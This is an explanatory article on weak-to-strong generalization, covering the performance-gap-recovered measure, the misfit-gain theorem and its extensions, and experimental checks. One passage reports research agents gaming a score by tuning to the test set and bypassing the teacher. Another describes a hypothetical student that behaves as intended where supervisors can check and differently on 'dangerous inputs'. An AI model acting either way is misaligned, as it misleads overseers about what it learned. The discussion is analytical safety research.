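# Why students outperform weak teachers: the theories and what they assume about the student's objective

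## What do theories of weak-to-strong gains explain, and what counts as a student's objective?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model (the student) learns a task only from the answers of a less capable model (the teacher, or weak supervisor) and ends up better at the task than its teacher. This reverses the usual practice of distillation, in which a small student learns from a large teacher.

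AI safety researchers care about this phenomenon because they expect to have trouble supervising future models. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. But people may not be able to reliably rate a million lines of intricate code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the human rater.

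### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started with a small language model that had been pretrained on a large body of general text. They made it the teacher by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of one task with the correct answers attached (true labels). The teacher then labeled a new set of examples, getting some wrong, and they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on true labels to measure how well it could do with proper supervision, a level they called the strong ceiling. Finally, they tested all three models on new examples and scored their answers against the true labels.

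Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. The measure also appears in theoretical work, such as the formal analysis of linear regression in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026).

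Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 sets of language questions, recast as two-way choices, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but they recovered almost none with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher the share fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, students predicted which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

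The researchers got much better results on the language questions by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the paper, acknowledged that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

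### Higher scores, and what they measure

Those figures date from December 2023, and later work has reported much higher ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research the problem autonomously, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours.

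That number should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test set. Transfer to other data is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They also allowed a wider range of methods than Burns and colleagues had, including ones that do not depend on generalization from the teacher's labels. Some agents bypassed the teacher altogether. One noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the student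 choose that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they show that a student can score well on PGR for reasons that no theory of learning from a weak teacher would cover.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard the teacher's least reliable labels, and their students do almost as well as students trained on true labels. They train a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each label is right, and they train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. Training the network requires true labels, though these can come from a different dataset. Across eight pairings of teacher and student on general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five pairings and better in one.

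Their measure, which they call recovery, starts from the student's own accuracy before training, while PGR starts from the teacher's accuracy. To show why this matters, the table below gives their accuracies for a 13-billion-parameter student whose teacher scored 43.1%. The PGR column is calculated from those accuracies using the formula above.

| What the student trained on | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
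|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for this task | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Teacher's labels, unfiltered | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12.2% |
| Teacher's labels, filtered | 80.9% | 0.99 | 95.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 1 | 100% |

The large model already had a PGR of 0.81 before the teacher labelled anything for it. Training on unfiltered labels then added less than one point of accuracy. Burns and colleagues similarly found that, on many tasks, prompting their largest models with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning. So a pretrained student's high PGR may owe little to training on the teacher's labels, and a theory of that training may have less to explain than one would infer from the PGR.

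### Why a perfect copy would gain nothing

It is still odd that the student outperforms its teacher at all, because training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. Some notation lets us state the problem precisely.

Let $x$ be an input and $f^*(x)$ the answer that the supervisors want; $f^*$ is the intended target. Let $f_T$ be the teacher's function and $f_S$ the student's function after training. The student's function class, $\mathcal{F}_S$, is the set of all functions that the student could become through changes to its trainable parameters. For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure how far apart two functions are by their average squared difference:

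$$d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2$$

(Strictly, the distance is the square root of this quantity, but the squared version is easier to work with.) The teacher's error is $d(f_T, f^*)$ and the student's error is $d(f_S, f^*)$. The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's error. The misfit, $d(f_S, f_T)$, is how much the student still disagrees with its teacher.

Suppose four equally likely inputs have intended answers 1, 1, 0, 0, and a teacher answers 1, 0, 0, 0. The teacher's error is 1/4. A student that copies the teacher exactly has the same error, zero misfit and zero gain. A student that answers 1, ½, 0, 0 has an error of 1/16, a misfit of 1/16 and a gain of 3/16.

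Suppose training finds the function in $\mathcal{F}_S$ with the smallest misfit. If $\mathcal{F}_S$ contains $f_T$, the smallest misfit is zero and only $f_T$ attains it, so the student copies the teacher and the gain is zero. A stronger student has a richer class, which is more likely to contain $f_T$. Burns and colleagues also concluded that, with unlimited data, naive fitting should give perfect imitation and a PGR of 0.

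Real students copy their teachers' errors to some extent. In the original experiments, students' agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy, so the students must have learned some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, accuracy on true labels often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language questions, but finding the peak requires true labels. Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. People who build training methods take the danger of copying seriously. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), direct imitation of a weaker model confines the student to a lower level of capability and degrades what it could already do. *Allspark* (2026)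 lists several recent methods that transfer the change a weak model underwent in training but not the rest of its behaviour.

Any theory of the gain must therefore include something that keeps $f_S$ away from $f_T$. Charikar and colleagues rely on the function class. They prove that when the class leaves out part of the teacher's error, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, sort much of the other work by the advantage it gives the student: greater capacity than the teacher, heavier regularization (a penalty on large or complicated solutions), or training that ends before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

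Their own model removes all of these. Teacher and student are linear models with the same features and training rule, and both train to convergence. The student still outperforms the teacher if the number of labels from the teacher falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels it lacks signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. The student can improve on the teacher because $m$ labelled examples confine its solution to an $m$-dimensional subspace, which may keep more of the teacher's signal than of its noise.

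### Four things "the student's objective" can mean

Each of these ingredients describes an influence, other than the labels, on what the student learns. That influence could be called the student's objective, but the phrase has at least four meanings, and a proof about one of them can leave the others open.

In the plainest sense, a student's objective is its training loss, the quantity that training reduces. In most of this work, the loss measures disagreement with the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues change the objective in this sense when they add a confidence term.

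The "student's objective" can also refer to the student's function class, $\mathcal{F}_S$. A student that can represent only straight lines will learn a straight line whatever the teacher's labels are. Theories usually assume realizability, meaning that $\mathcal{F}_S$ contains the target function $f^*$.

The student also has a preference among the functions in its class. Many functions may fit the same labels equally well, and architecture, regularization, training length and pretraining together determine which one training finds. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that the student can learn any weighted sum of them, and that the intended target is $x_1$ alone. The teacher correctly labels a single input, (1, 1), as 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits this label, including the intended pair, (1, 0). The training rule in Zeinalpour and Najafi's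 linear model picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (½, ½). On the new input (1, 0), the student therefore answers ½ instead of the intended 1.

This student learned something other than the intended target, even though it could represent that target and its only label was correct. With the same loss, class and label, pretraining can move the result toward the intended target or away from it. If the pretrained features scale $x_1$ up tenfold, the same rule gives 100/101 on the new input, which is nearly correct. If they scale $x_2$ up tenfold instead, it gives 1/101. The student has then nearly learned $x_2$, which is a rival target, meaning a different function that the student can also represent and that agrees with the intended one wherever the teacher's labels are informative.

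So saying that a student can represent the intended target is a much weaker claim than saying that it tends to learn it. Charikar and colleagues need only the weaker claim for their main theorem because their student fits the teacher over the whole distribution of inputs, where a single function in the class comes closest. With limited labels or training time, the result also depends on which functions the student tends to learn. For instance, in two of the cases in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the outcome depends on how the intended target lines up with what the student learns. The student beats its teacher in these cases if and only if the held-out components of the target are negligible compared with the teacher's error. For pretrained language models, Burns and colleagues argue informally that the student's preference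 favours the intended task, since that task should already be salient to the student.

In the remaining, everyday sense, an objective is a goal that makes the student's behaviour depend on its situation. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls contexts in which an AI system could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs". A student with a goal of its own might answer as intended on every input that a supervisor can check, and differently on the dangerous ones. A theorist could write such a student as a function in $\mathcal{F}_S$, but most of the theories model only the loss, the class and the preference, with no term for a goal or for what the student could achieve by acting on it. They also tend to average error over a single distribution of inputs, used for both training and testing. If one input in ten thousand is dangerous, an error of 1 on each of them adds 0.0001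 to the student's mean squared error. A student whose error on all other inputs was half its teacher's would still show a large gain.

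## Why can disagreement with the teacher measure improvement?

Charikar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the amount by which the two still disagree after training. Under those conditions, disagreement that looks like a failure to learn reflects an improvement. This would be useful to know about a real student, because measuring the improvement directly requires true labels, whereas measuring the misfit requires only unlabelled inputs and the two models' answers to them.

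### The theorem and its premises

In the notation already introduced, their Theorem 1 reads:

$$d(f_S, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_T, f^*) - d(f_S, f_T)$$

In other words, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The theorem has four premises. The loss must be the squared difference, both in training the student and in scoring the two models, so the task must have numerical answers. The class of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that if it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Charikar and colleagues have in mind a pretrained network in which only the last layer trains. The fixed part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the student learns a linear function of that list. A weighted average of two linear functions is also linear, so this class is convex, but the class usually isn't convex if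 all the layers train.

Training must also find the function in the class with the smallest average misfit, over the same distribution of inputs on which the models are later scored. And the class must contain $f^*$, which is the realizability assumption. For the network just described, this means that some setting of the last layer reproduces the intended target exactly.

The theorem holds with any function as the teacher, and later papers loosen its assumptions about the student. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses and some non-convex classes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity and realizability assumptions but adds an error term.

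### The proof is a projection

We can treat each function as a point in space, with $d$ as the squared distance between two points. The student's class is a region that contains the intended target but usually not the teacher. Training yields the point in this region nearest to the teacher, which is called the projection of the teacher onto the region.

Suppose the region is flat, like a tabletop, and the teacher is a point above it. The student is the nearest point on the table, which is directly below the teacher. The teacher, the student and the intended target form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the student. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the target equals the squared distance from the student to the target plus the squared distance from the teacher to the student. That last term is the misfit, so in the flat case the gain exactly equals the misfit.

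For a convex region that isn't flat, the angle at the student may be wider than a right angle, but it can't be narrower. To see why, take any function $g$ in the student's class. Adding and subtracting $f_S$ inside the square gives

$$d(f_T, g) = d(f_S, g) + d(f_S, f_T) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x) - f_S(x))(f_S(x) - f_T(x))\big]$$

The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. Consider the function $f_S + t(g - f_S)$, which lies a small fraction $t$ of the way from the student to $g$. It is a weighted average of two functions in the class, so by convexity it belongs to the class too. Since $f_S$ has the smallest misfit in the class, this new function must be at least as far from the teacher. Writing out its distance from the teacher and subtracting the misfit of $f_S$ leaves

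$$t^2\, d(f_S, g) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x) - f_S(x))(f_S(x) - f_T(x))\big] \ge 0$$

Now divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. The first term vanishes and the expectation has to be at least zero. Dropping it from the earlier equation gives

$$d(f_S, g) \;\le\; d(f_T, g) - d(f_S, f_T) \qquad \text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{F}_S$$

Realizability says that $f^*$ is one of these functions, and setting $g = f^*$ gives Theorem 1.

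Charikar and colleagues take the geometric theorem from Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), which credits it to Pythagoras.

The premises also imply that the misfit can't be larger than the teacher's own error, because the student is at least as close to the teacher as any other function in the class, and the class contains $f^*$. If the misfit is larger than that, at least one premise doesn't hold.

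### The student also gets closer to every rival

The proof uses the intended target only in its last line. Until then, $g$ can be any function in the student's class, so the student ends up closer than the teacher to every function in the class by at least the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju build on this general inequality, which they state for every member of a closed convex class. In the tabletop picture, a point that drops straight down onto the table gets closer to every point on the table.

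To see what this means for a rival target, suppose each input is three independent coin flips, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each scored as +1 or −1. Let $(a, b, c)$ denote the function $ax_1 + bx_2 + cx_3$. Because the flips are independent, the average squared difference between two such functions is the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

Suppose the intended target is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the teacher is $(1, 0, 0.5)$. The teacher's first weight is correct, but it puts no weight on the second flip and some on the third, which is irrelevant to the task. Its error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the student can use only the first two flips, the closest it can get to the teacher is $(1, 0, 0)$, with a misfit of 0.25 and an error of 1. The gain is 0.25, as the theorem guarantees.

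Now suppose the supervisors had wanted $(1, -1, 0)$ instead, and the teacher gave the same labels. The student would learn the same function. The distance from the target would again be 1.25 for the teacher and 1 for the student, and the misfit would still be 0.25.

| Target | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)$, intended | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
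| $(1, -1, 0)$, rival | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The student has improved on both targets by dropping the third flip, which neither target uses. It has learned nothing about the second flip, on which the two targets directly conflict.

Charikar and colleagues remark that, under realizability, any misfit is always "in the correct direction". This is as true for the rival as for the intended target. When the class is flat, training on the teacher's labels brings the student closer than the teacher to every function in the class by the same amount, so it can't change how much closer the student is to one function than to another. Suppose the teacher had leaned slightly towards the rival, with weights $(1, -0.2, 0.5)$. Its distance would be 1.69 from the intended target and 0.89 from the rival. The student would learn $(1, -0.2, 0)$, at distances of 1.44 and 0.64. Teacher and student would both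 be 0.8 closer to the rival than to the intended target.

A class that leaves out the rival can give a different result. Suppose the leaning teacher is the same, but the student can give the second flip only a zero or positive weight. This class is still convex and still contains the intended target. The function in it closest to the teacher is now $(1, 0, 0)$. The misfit is 0.29, while the error against the intended target falls by 0.69, from 1.69 to 1. The distance from the rival, which the student can no longer represent, rises from 0.89 to 1. So restricting the class can favour the intended target, but somebody has to know which restriction to impose. Realizability guarantees only that the intended target is in the class, so the class may still contain rivals.

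This also limits what a supervisor can learn from a large misfit when the student might be drawn to a target of its own. Under the four premises, a large misfit shows that the student has dropped a part of the teacher's answers that no function in its class could fit.

For flat classes, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) splits the teacher's error into a part that lies within the student's class and a part that lies outside it. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. In the example, the missing weight on the second flip belongs to the first part, because the student can ignore that flip too. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for students trained on finite samples, whose representations need not be perfect. Such a student does not repeat errors that fall outside the main directions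 of its representation, even if it fits the wrong labels in its training data.

If the student in the example could also use the third flip, its class would contain the teacher, so the student would gain nothing. According to the theorem, a student gains most when its features can represent the intended target but as little as possible of the teacher's mistakes.

### Training that stops short, and inputs that change

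The proof assumes that the student is the closest function in its class to the teacher. Many training methods deliberately avoid this. Regularization, for example, often shrinks the student's answers towards zero.

Li and Cai give a small example in which shrinkage breaks the theorem. The correct output is always 1, and the training rule makes the student output half of what the teacher outputs. If the teacher outputs 2, the student outputs 1. This removes the teacher's error of 1, so the misfit and the gain are both 1. If the teacher outputs 1, the student outputs ½. The misfit is then 0.25, but the error rises from 0 to 0.25. Realizability holds in both cases, because the student could have represented the correct output. Li and Cai also prove that, among linear training rules, only projection makes the extra term in the student's error vanish for all targets and teachers. Theories that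 attribute the gain to regularization or early stopping therefore need a different argument.

A change in the inputs can cause the same problem even if the training stays the same. In the first version of the coin example, the intended target was $(1, 1, 0)$, the teacher $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and the student $(1, 0, 0)$. Suppose the flips are independent during training, but in later use the third flip always matches the second. The teacher's weight on the third flip now makes up for half of the missing second weight, so the teacher's error drops to 0.25. The student puts no weight on the third flip, so its error is still 1. The misfit is 0.25, as it was in training, but the gain is now −0.75. The theorem doesn't apply because, on the new inputs, the student is no longer the closest function in its class to the teacher.

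### A target that the student can only approximate

Realizability is a lot to ask of a real model. Charikar and colleagues relax it in their Theorem 2, together with the assumption of unlimited data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of the best function in the student's class, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ is the realizable case. Let $\hat f_S$ be the function in the class that fits a sample of $n$ teacher-labelled inputs best. If the answers of all the functions involved stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

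$$d(\hat f_S, f^*) \le d(f_T, f^*) - d(\hat f_S, f_T) + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $C$ measures how complex the class is, and the $O$ terms leave out constant factors. The two sampling terms vanish as the sample grows, but because of the fourth root, making them ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many labels. More labels do not shrink the term in $\varepsilon$. Because that term uses the square root of $\varepsilon$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 enters the bound as 0.1 times a constant. If the misfit is smaller than these terms, the bound does not establish whether the student improved.

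The proof again treats the intended target like any other function, so the same kind of bound holds for any rival that the class can approximate to within the same $\varepsilon$.

For a flat class it is possible to say exactly what happens, and the calculation is short. Split every function into the part that the student's class can represent and the part outside it, and write $Q$ for the operation that keeps only the outside part. The student copies the inside part of the teacher and has no outside part at all. On the inside part, then, student and teacher make the same error. On the outside part, the teacher's error is the squared size of $Qf_T - Qf^*$ and the student's is the squared size of $Qf^*$. The misfit is the squared size of $Qf_T$. Subtracting the student's error from the teacher's gives

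$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\langle Qf_T, Qf^* \rangle$$

where $\langle Qf_T, Qf^* \rangle$ is the average over inputs of the product of the two functions. Li and Cai prove a more general version of this for any linear training rule. Under realizability $Qf^*$ is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise it matters whether the teacher was right about the things that the student can't represent. If the part of the teacher's answers that the student drops was pointing the right way, the second term is positive and the gain is smaller than the misfit. It may well be negative.

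Suppose the intended target is $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and the teacher is $(1, 0, 0.4)$, which has an error of 0.01. The student can use only the first flip, so it learns $(1, 0, 0)$. The misfit is 0.16, but the student's error is 0.25 because it has lost the third component, which the teacher had nearly right. The formula gives 0.16 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.24, which is the teacher's error minus the student's.

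Theorem 2 holds in this case. Its proof gives the $\varepsilon$ terms explicitly for unlimited data, and with the example's numbers they imply that the student's error is at most 0.45. That bound is too loose to show whether the student improves on a teacher whose error is 0.01.

How large must a misfit be before it guarantees a gain? Li and Cai work out the full range of gains that are possible when the part of the target outside the class has a known maximum size. If nothing else is known about that part, the range is

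$$\text{misfit} \pm 2\sqrt{\varepsilon \times \text{misfit}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest error that the best function in the class might have. The lower end is above zero only when the misfit is more than four times $\varepsilon$. In the last example $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so the misfit would have to exceed 1. It was 0.16, for which the range runs from −0.24 to 0.56, and the example sits right at the bottom.

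Li and Cai also construct a case in which the misfit doesn't determine even whether the student is better or worse than the teacher. Again there are three coin flips, and the student can use the first two. The teacher is $(2, 1, 1)$, so the student learns $(2, 1, 0)$ and the misfit is 1. The target is either $(0.5, 0, 1)$ or its opposite, $(-0.5, 0, -1)$. The student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. Because the inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, telling them apart requires some information about the target, however much unlabelled data is available.

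### What the experiments found

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks, where they could control how well the student's representation matched the truth. They used a randomly initialized network with five hidden layers as the true representation, and defined each task as a random linear function of its 16 outputs. The teacher was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Both learned their representations from ten such tasks, with 2,000 truly labeled examples per task. They then froze the representations and drew 100 new tasks. For each new task, they fitted the teacher's last layer to 2,000 true labels, had the teacher label 2,000 new inputs, and fitted the student's last layer to the teacher's labels.

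This experiment had two variations. In the first, the student received the true representation itself, so realizability held exactly. In the second, neither model was pretrained. Each model's representation was the true one with random noise added to its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher.

In all three versions the gain was, in their words, "more or less exactly the misfit". When the student had the true representation, this had to happen, up to sampling and optimization error, because its class was flat. The other two versions are a better test, because the second term of the gain formula could have made the gain differ from the misfit. Apparently that term was small. But the students in these two versions had representations that came either from correctly labelled tasks of the same family as the test tasks or from the true representation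 with a little noise, so they had the features that the intended target needed before the teacher labelled anything. Xue and colleagues make a related criticism, that the theory assumes the student has a high-quality representation.

The student in the molecular experiments was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on molecules, whose features nobody had designed around the task. The teachers were two-layer models of several sizes with much less pretraining. The tasks were to predict physical properties such as solubility and lipophilicity (how readily a substance dissolves in fats) on three datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the misfit again accurately characterized the gain. Their plots show the two rising together, but the theorem is stronger, because it requires the student's error to be no higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit.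 The averages they report are enough to check this directly. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest teachers, with the shortfall calculated as the difference between the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Teacher's hidden size | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's actual error | Shortfall of gain against misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
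| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| ESOL | 8 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 3.16 |
| FreeSolv | 96 | 1.09 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| FreeSolv | 8 | 6.76 | 10.45 | 3.69 |

If Theorem 1 applied, no shortfall would be above zero, but the shortfall was above zero for all eight teachers on all three datasets. The shortfalls are small on Lipop. On the other two datasets they are often larger than the limit the theorem would have set on the student's error, although the FreeSolv numbers in particular vary a lot between the three ways of splitting the data.

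For four of the eight ESOL teachers, and for one on FreeSolv, the average misfit was larger than the teacher's error, which, as noted above, can't happen if the premises hold. Charikar and colleagues read the negative values as a sign that the error terms of Theorem 2 are not negligible here. The student's features may not fully capture the property, there may have been too few labels, or both. In either case, the molecular results support a looser claim than the theorem's, that students which disagree more with their teachers tend to improve on them more. The researchers report largely the same trend for two kinds of language task with numerical answers, scoring essays by learners of English and rating French reviews of public services.

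Mulgund and Pabbaraju found a similar shortfall in classification experiments on text and images, where the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. They attributed much of it to failed realizability, since their students still made noticeable errors after training on true labels. To check this, they scored the models against the answers of the best student trained on true labels instead of against the truth, and gain and misfit then agreed much more closely.

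This supports their diagnosis, but it also shows that the theorem depends little on the truth. The substitute target worked because the student could represent it. By the same argument, any other function in the class would have worked, including one that nobody wanted the student to learn.

### When misfit measures loss

Charikar and colleagues also repeated their artificial experiments with the roles reversed. The eight-layer network became the teacher and the two-layer network the student, and in the noise version the student got the noisier representation. This time, the more the student disagreed with its teacher, the worse it performed, and the drop was about as large as the gain had been for the same amount of disagreement in the original experiments.

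The gain formula also explains the opposite case, where the student does worse than its teacher. A good enough teacher is nearly identical to the intended target, so the parts of each that lie outside the student's class are nearly the same. The second term is then about twice the misfit, which makes the gain about minus the misfit.

A larger network is not always the stronger model. In a further test, the researchers restored the original roles, with the eight-layer network as the student and the two-layer network as the teacher, but cut the pretraining from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250. With so little data, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and misfit again measured how much worse the student did than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the labels "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of the representation,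 and not on expressive power alone. They could judge that quality because they had made up the tasks and knew the true answers. A supervisor who saw only the teacher's labels and the student's answers could have measured the misfit, but would have needed some other way to tell whether it was a gain or a loss.

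## Does the misfit result hold for classification and for neural networks?

The squared-loss theorem covers tasks with numerical answers and students with a convex class. A language model trained to choose between answers usually meets neither condition, because it outputs probabilities, is trained with cross-entropy loss, and has a non-convex class. Four papers try to extend the misfit result to such models, and they differ mainly in how they handle realizability.

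### From squared differences to cross-entropy

Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and a model's output is its probability of yes. If the correct probability is $p$ and the model's is $q$, the cross-entropy is

$$\text{CE}(p, q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

The KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, is zero only when the two probabilities match. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the correct answer is. It doesn't depend on the model, so the difference between two models' cross-entropies equals the difference between their KL divergences, and a theorem about one difference also applies to the other.

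Mulgund and Pabbaraju use the fact that KL divergence and the squared difference belong to one family, the Bregman divergences. Take any smooth function $\psi$ whose graph curves upwards everywhere. Its Bregman divergence is

$$D_\psi(a, b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \psi'(b)\,(a-b)$$

which is the height of the curve at $a$ above the tangent line at $b$. Choosing $\psi(a) = a^2$ gives $(a-b)^2$, and choosing $\psi(a) = a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$ gives $\text{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$. Most Bregman divergences change when $a$ and $b$ swap places, so it matters which model comes first.

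The projection argument survives this change. If the student minimizes the average of $D_\psi(f_S, f_T)$ over a convex class, then every function in the class is closer to the student than to the teacher by at least that average. With realizability, the intended target is one of those functions. For classification, the result is

$$\text{KL}(f^*\|f_S) \;\le\; \text{KL}(f^*\|f_T) - \text{KL}(f_S\|f_T)$$

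where each term is now an average over inputs. Realizability stays in full, and so does its weakness: the inequality holds just as well for any rival target in the class.

The misfit here is reverse KL, which puts the student first. Ordinary training uses forward KL, which puts the teacher first. The order matters. Suppose the correct probability is 0.9 on every input, the teacher always predicts 0.5, and the student can predict any constant from 0.9 up to, but not including, 1. In either direction, the student closest to the teacher predicts 0.9, which is correct. The gain and the reverse misfit are both KL(0.9‖0.5), or 0.37, so the theorem holds with equality. The forward misfit is KL(0.5‖0.9), or 0.51, which overstates the gain.

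Forward KL still offers some protection. Write $f(i)$ for the probability that a function gives to answer $i$. If the class is convex and contains $f^*$, moving the student slightly towards $f^*$ can't lower the forward loss, which works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_i \frac{f_T(i)\,f^*(i)}{f_S(i)} \le 1$$

The gain is $-\mathbb{E}_x \sum_i f^*(i)\log\frac{f_T(i)}{f_S(i)}$. Because the logarithm is concave, the gain is at least minus the logarithm of the left-hand side above, which is at least zero. Under these assumptions, a student trained in the usual direction therefore can't do worse than its teacher, but its gain is no longer guaranteed to be as large as its forward misfit.

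Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the reverse-KL guarantee in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They present realizability as a condition on what the frozen part of the network learned in pretraining. A second theorem weakens this condition as Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2 does, by adding a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and two sampling terms, where $\varepsilon$ is again the error of the best function in the class. The sampling terms now shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many labels instead of ten thousand times as many.

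Both theorems still need a convex class. Yao and colleagues give a linear last layer as an example, but classification also converts the layer's output into probabilities, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that this destroys convexity.

### Many heads in place of a convex class

A trainable last layer of this kind is called a head. Suppose a head takes one number $x$ and outputs $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $w$ is its only weight. A head with $w = 0$ always outputs 0.5. A head with $w = 4$ outputs 0.98 at $x = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $x = 2$. The average of the two heads is about 0.74 at $x = 1$ and 0.75 at $x = 2$. No single head can match both averages, because one that outputs 0.74 at $x = 1$ has to output 0.89 at $x = 2$.

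Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore put $k$ heads on the same frozen network, and the student learns a weighted average of their probabilities. As $k$ grows, the set of such averages approaches a convex class. For finite $k$, the gain can fall short of the misfit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ when there are $c$ possible answers. The proof treats any large average as a probability distribution over heads. The average of $k$ heads drawn at random from it is nearly the same function, so some set of $k$ heads must come at least that close. The proof also requires the heads' probabilities to stay away from zero, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

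This replaces the convexity assumption but keeps realizability, since a single head must still be able to reproduce the intended target. It also enlarges the student's class. If one head can represent the intended target and another can represent a rival target, the student can now learn any blend of the two.

On artificial tasks with 2, 10, 50 and 100 possible answers, the gains of students with 100 heads closely tracked their misfits, with more scatter at 100 answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju then used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to teach three larger versions of itself on four text datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than the teacher, and both the misfit and the gain rose with student size. The same happened when AlexNet, an early image classifier, taught two stronger vision models. But the misfit exceeded the gain in these experiments.

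They also varied the number of heads, $k$, from 1 to 100. The discrepancy between misfit and gain shrank as $k$ grew on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible answers. With 100 heads, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is still above 3 for ImageNet, compared with 0.14 for a yes-or-no task. The reverse loss is also not convex in the heads' weights, so training may not find the minimum that the theorem assumes.

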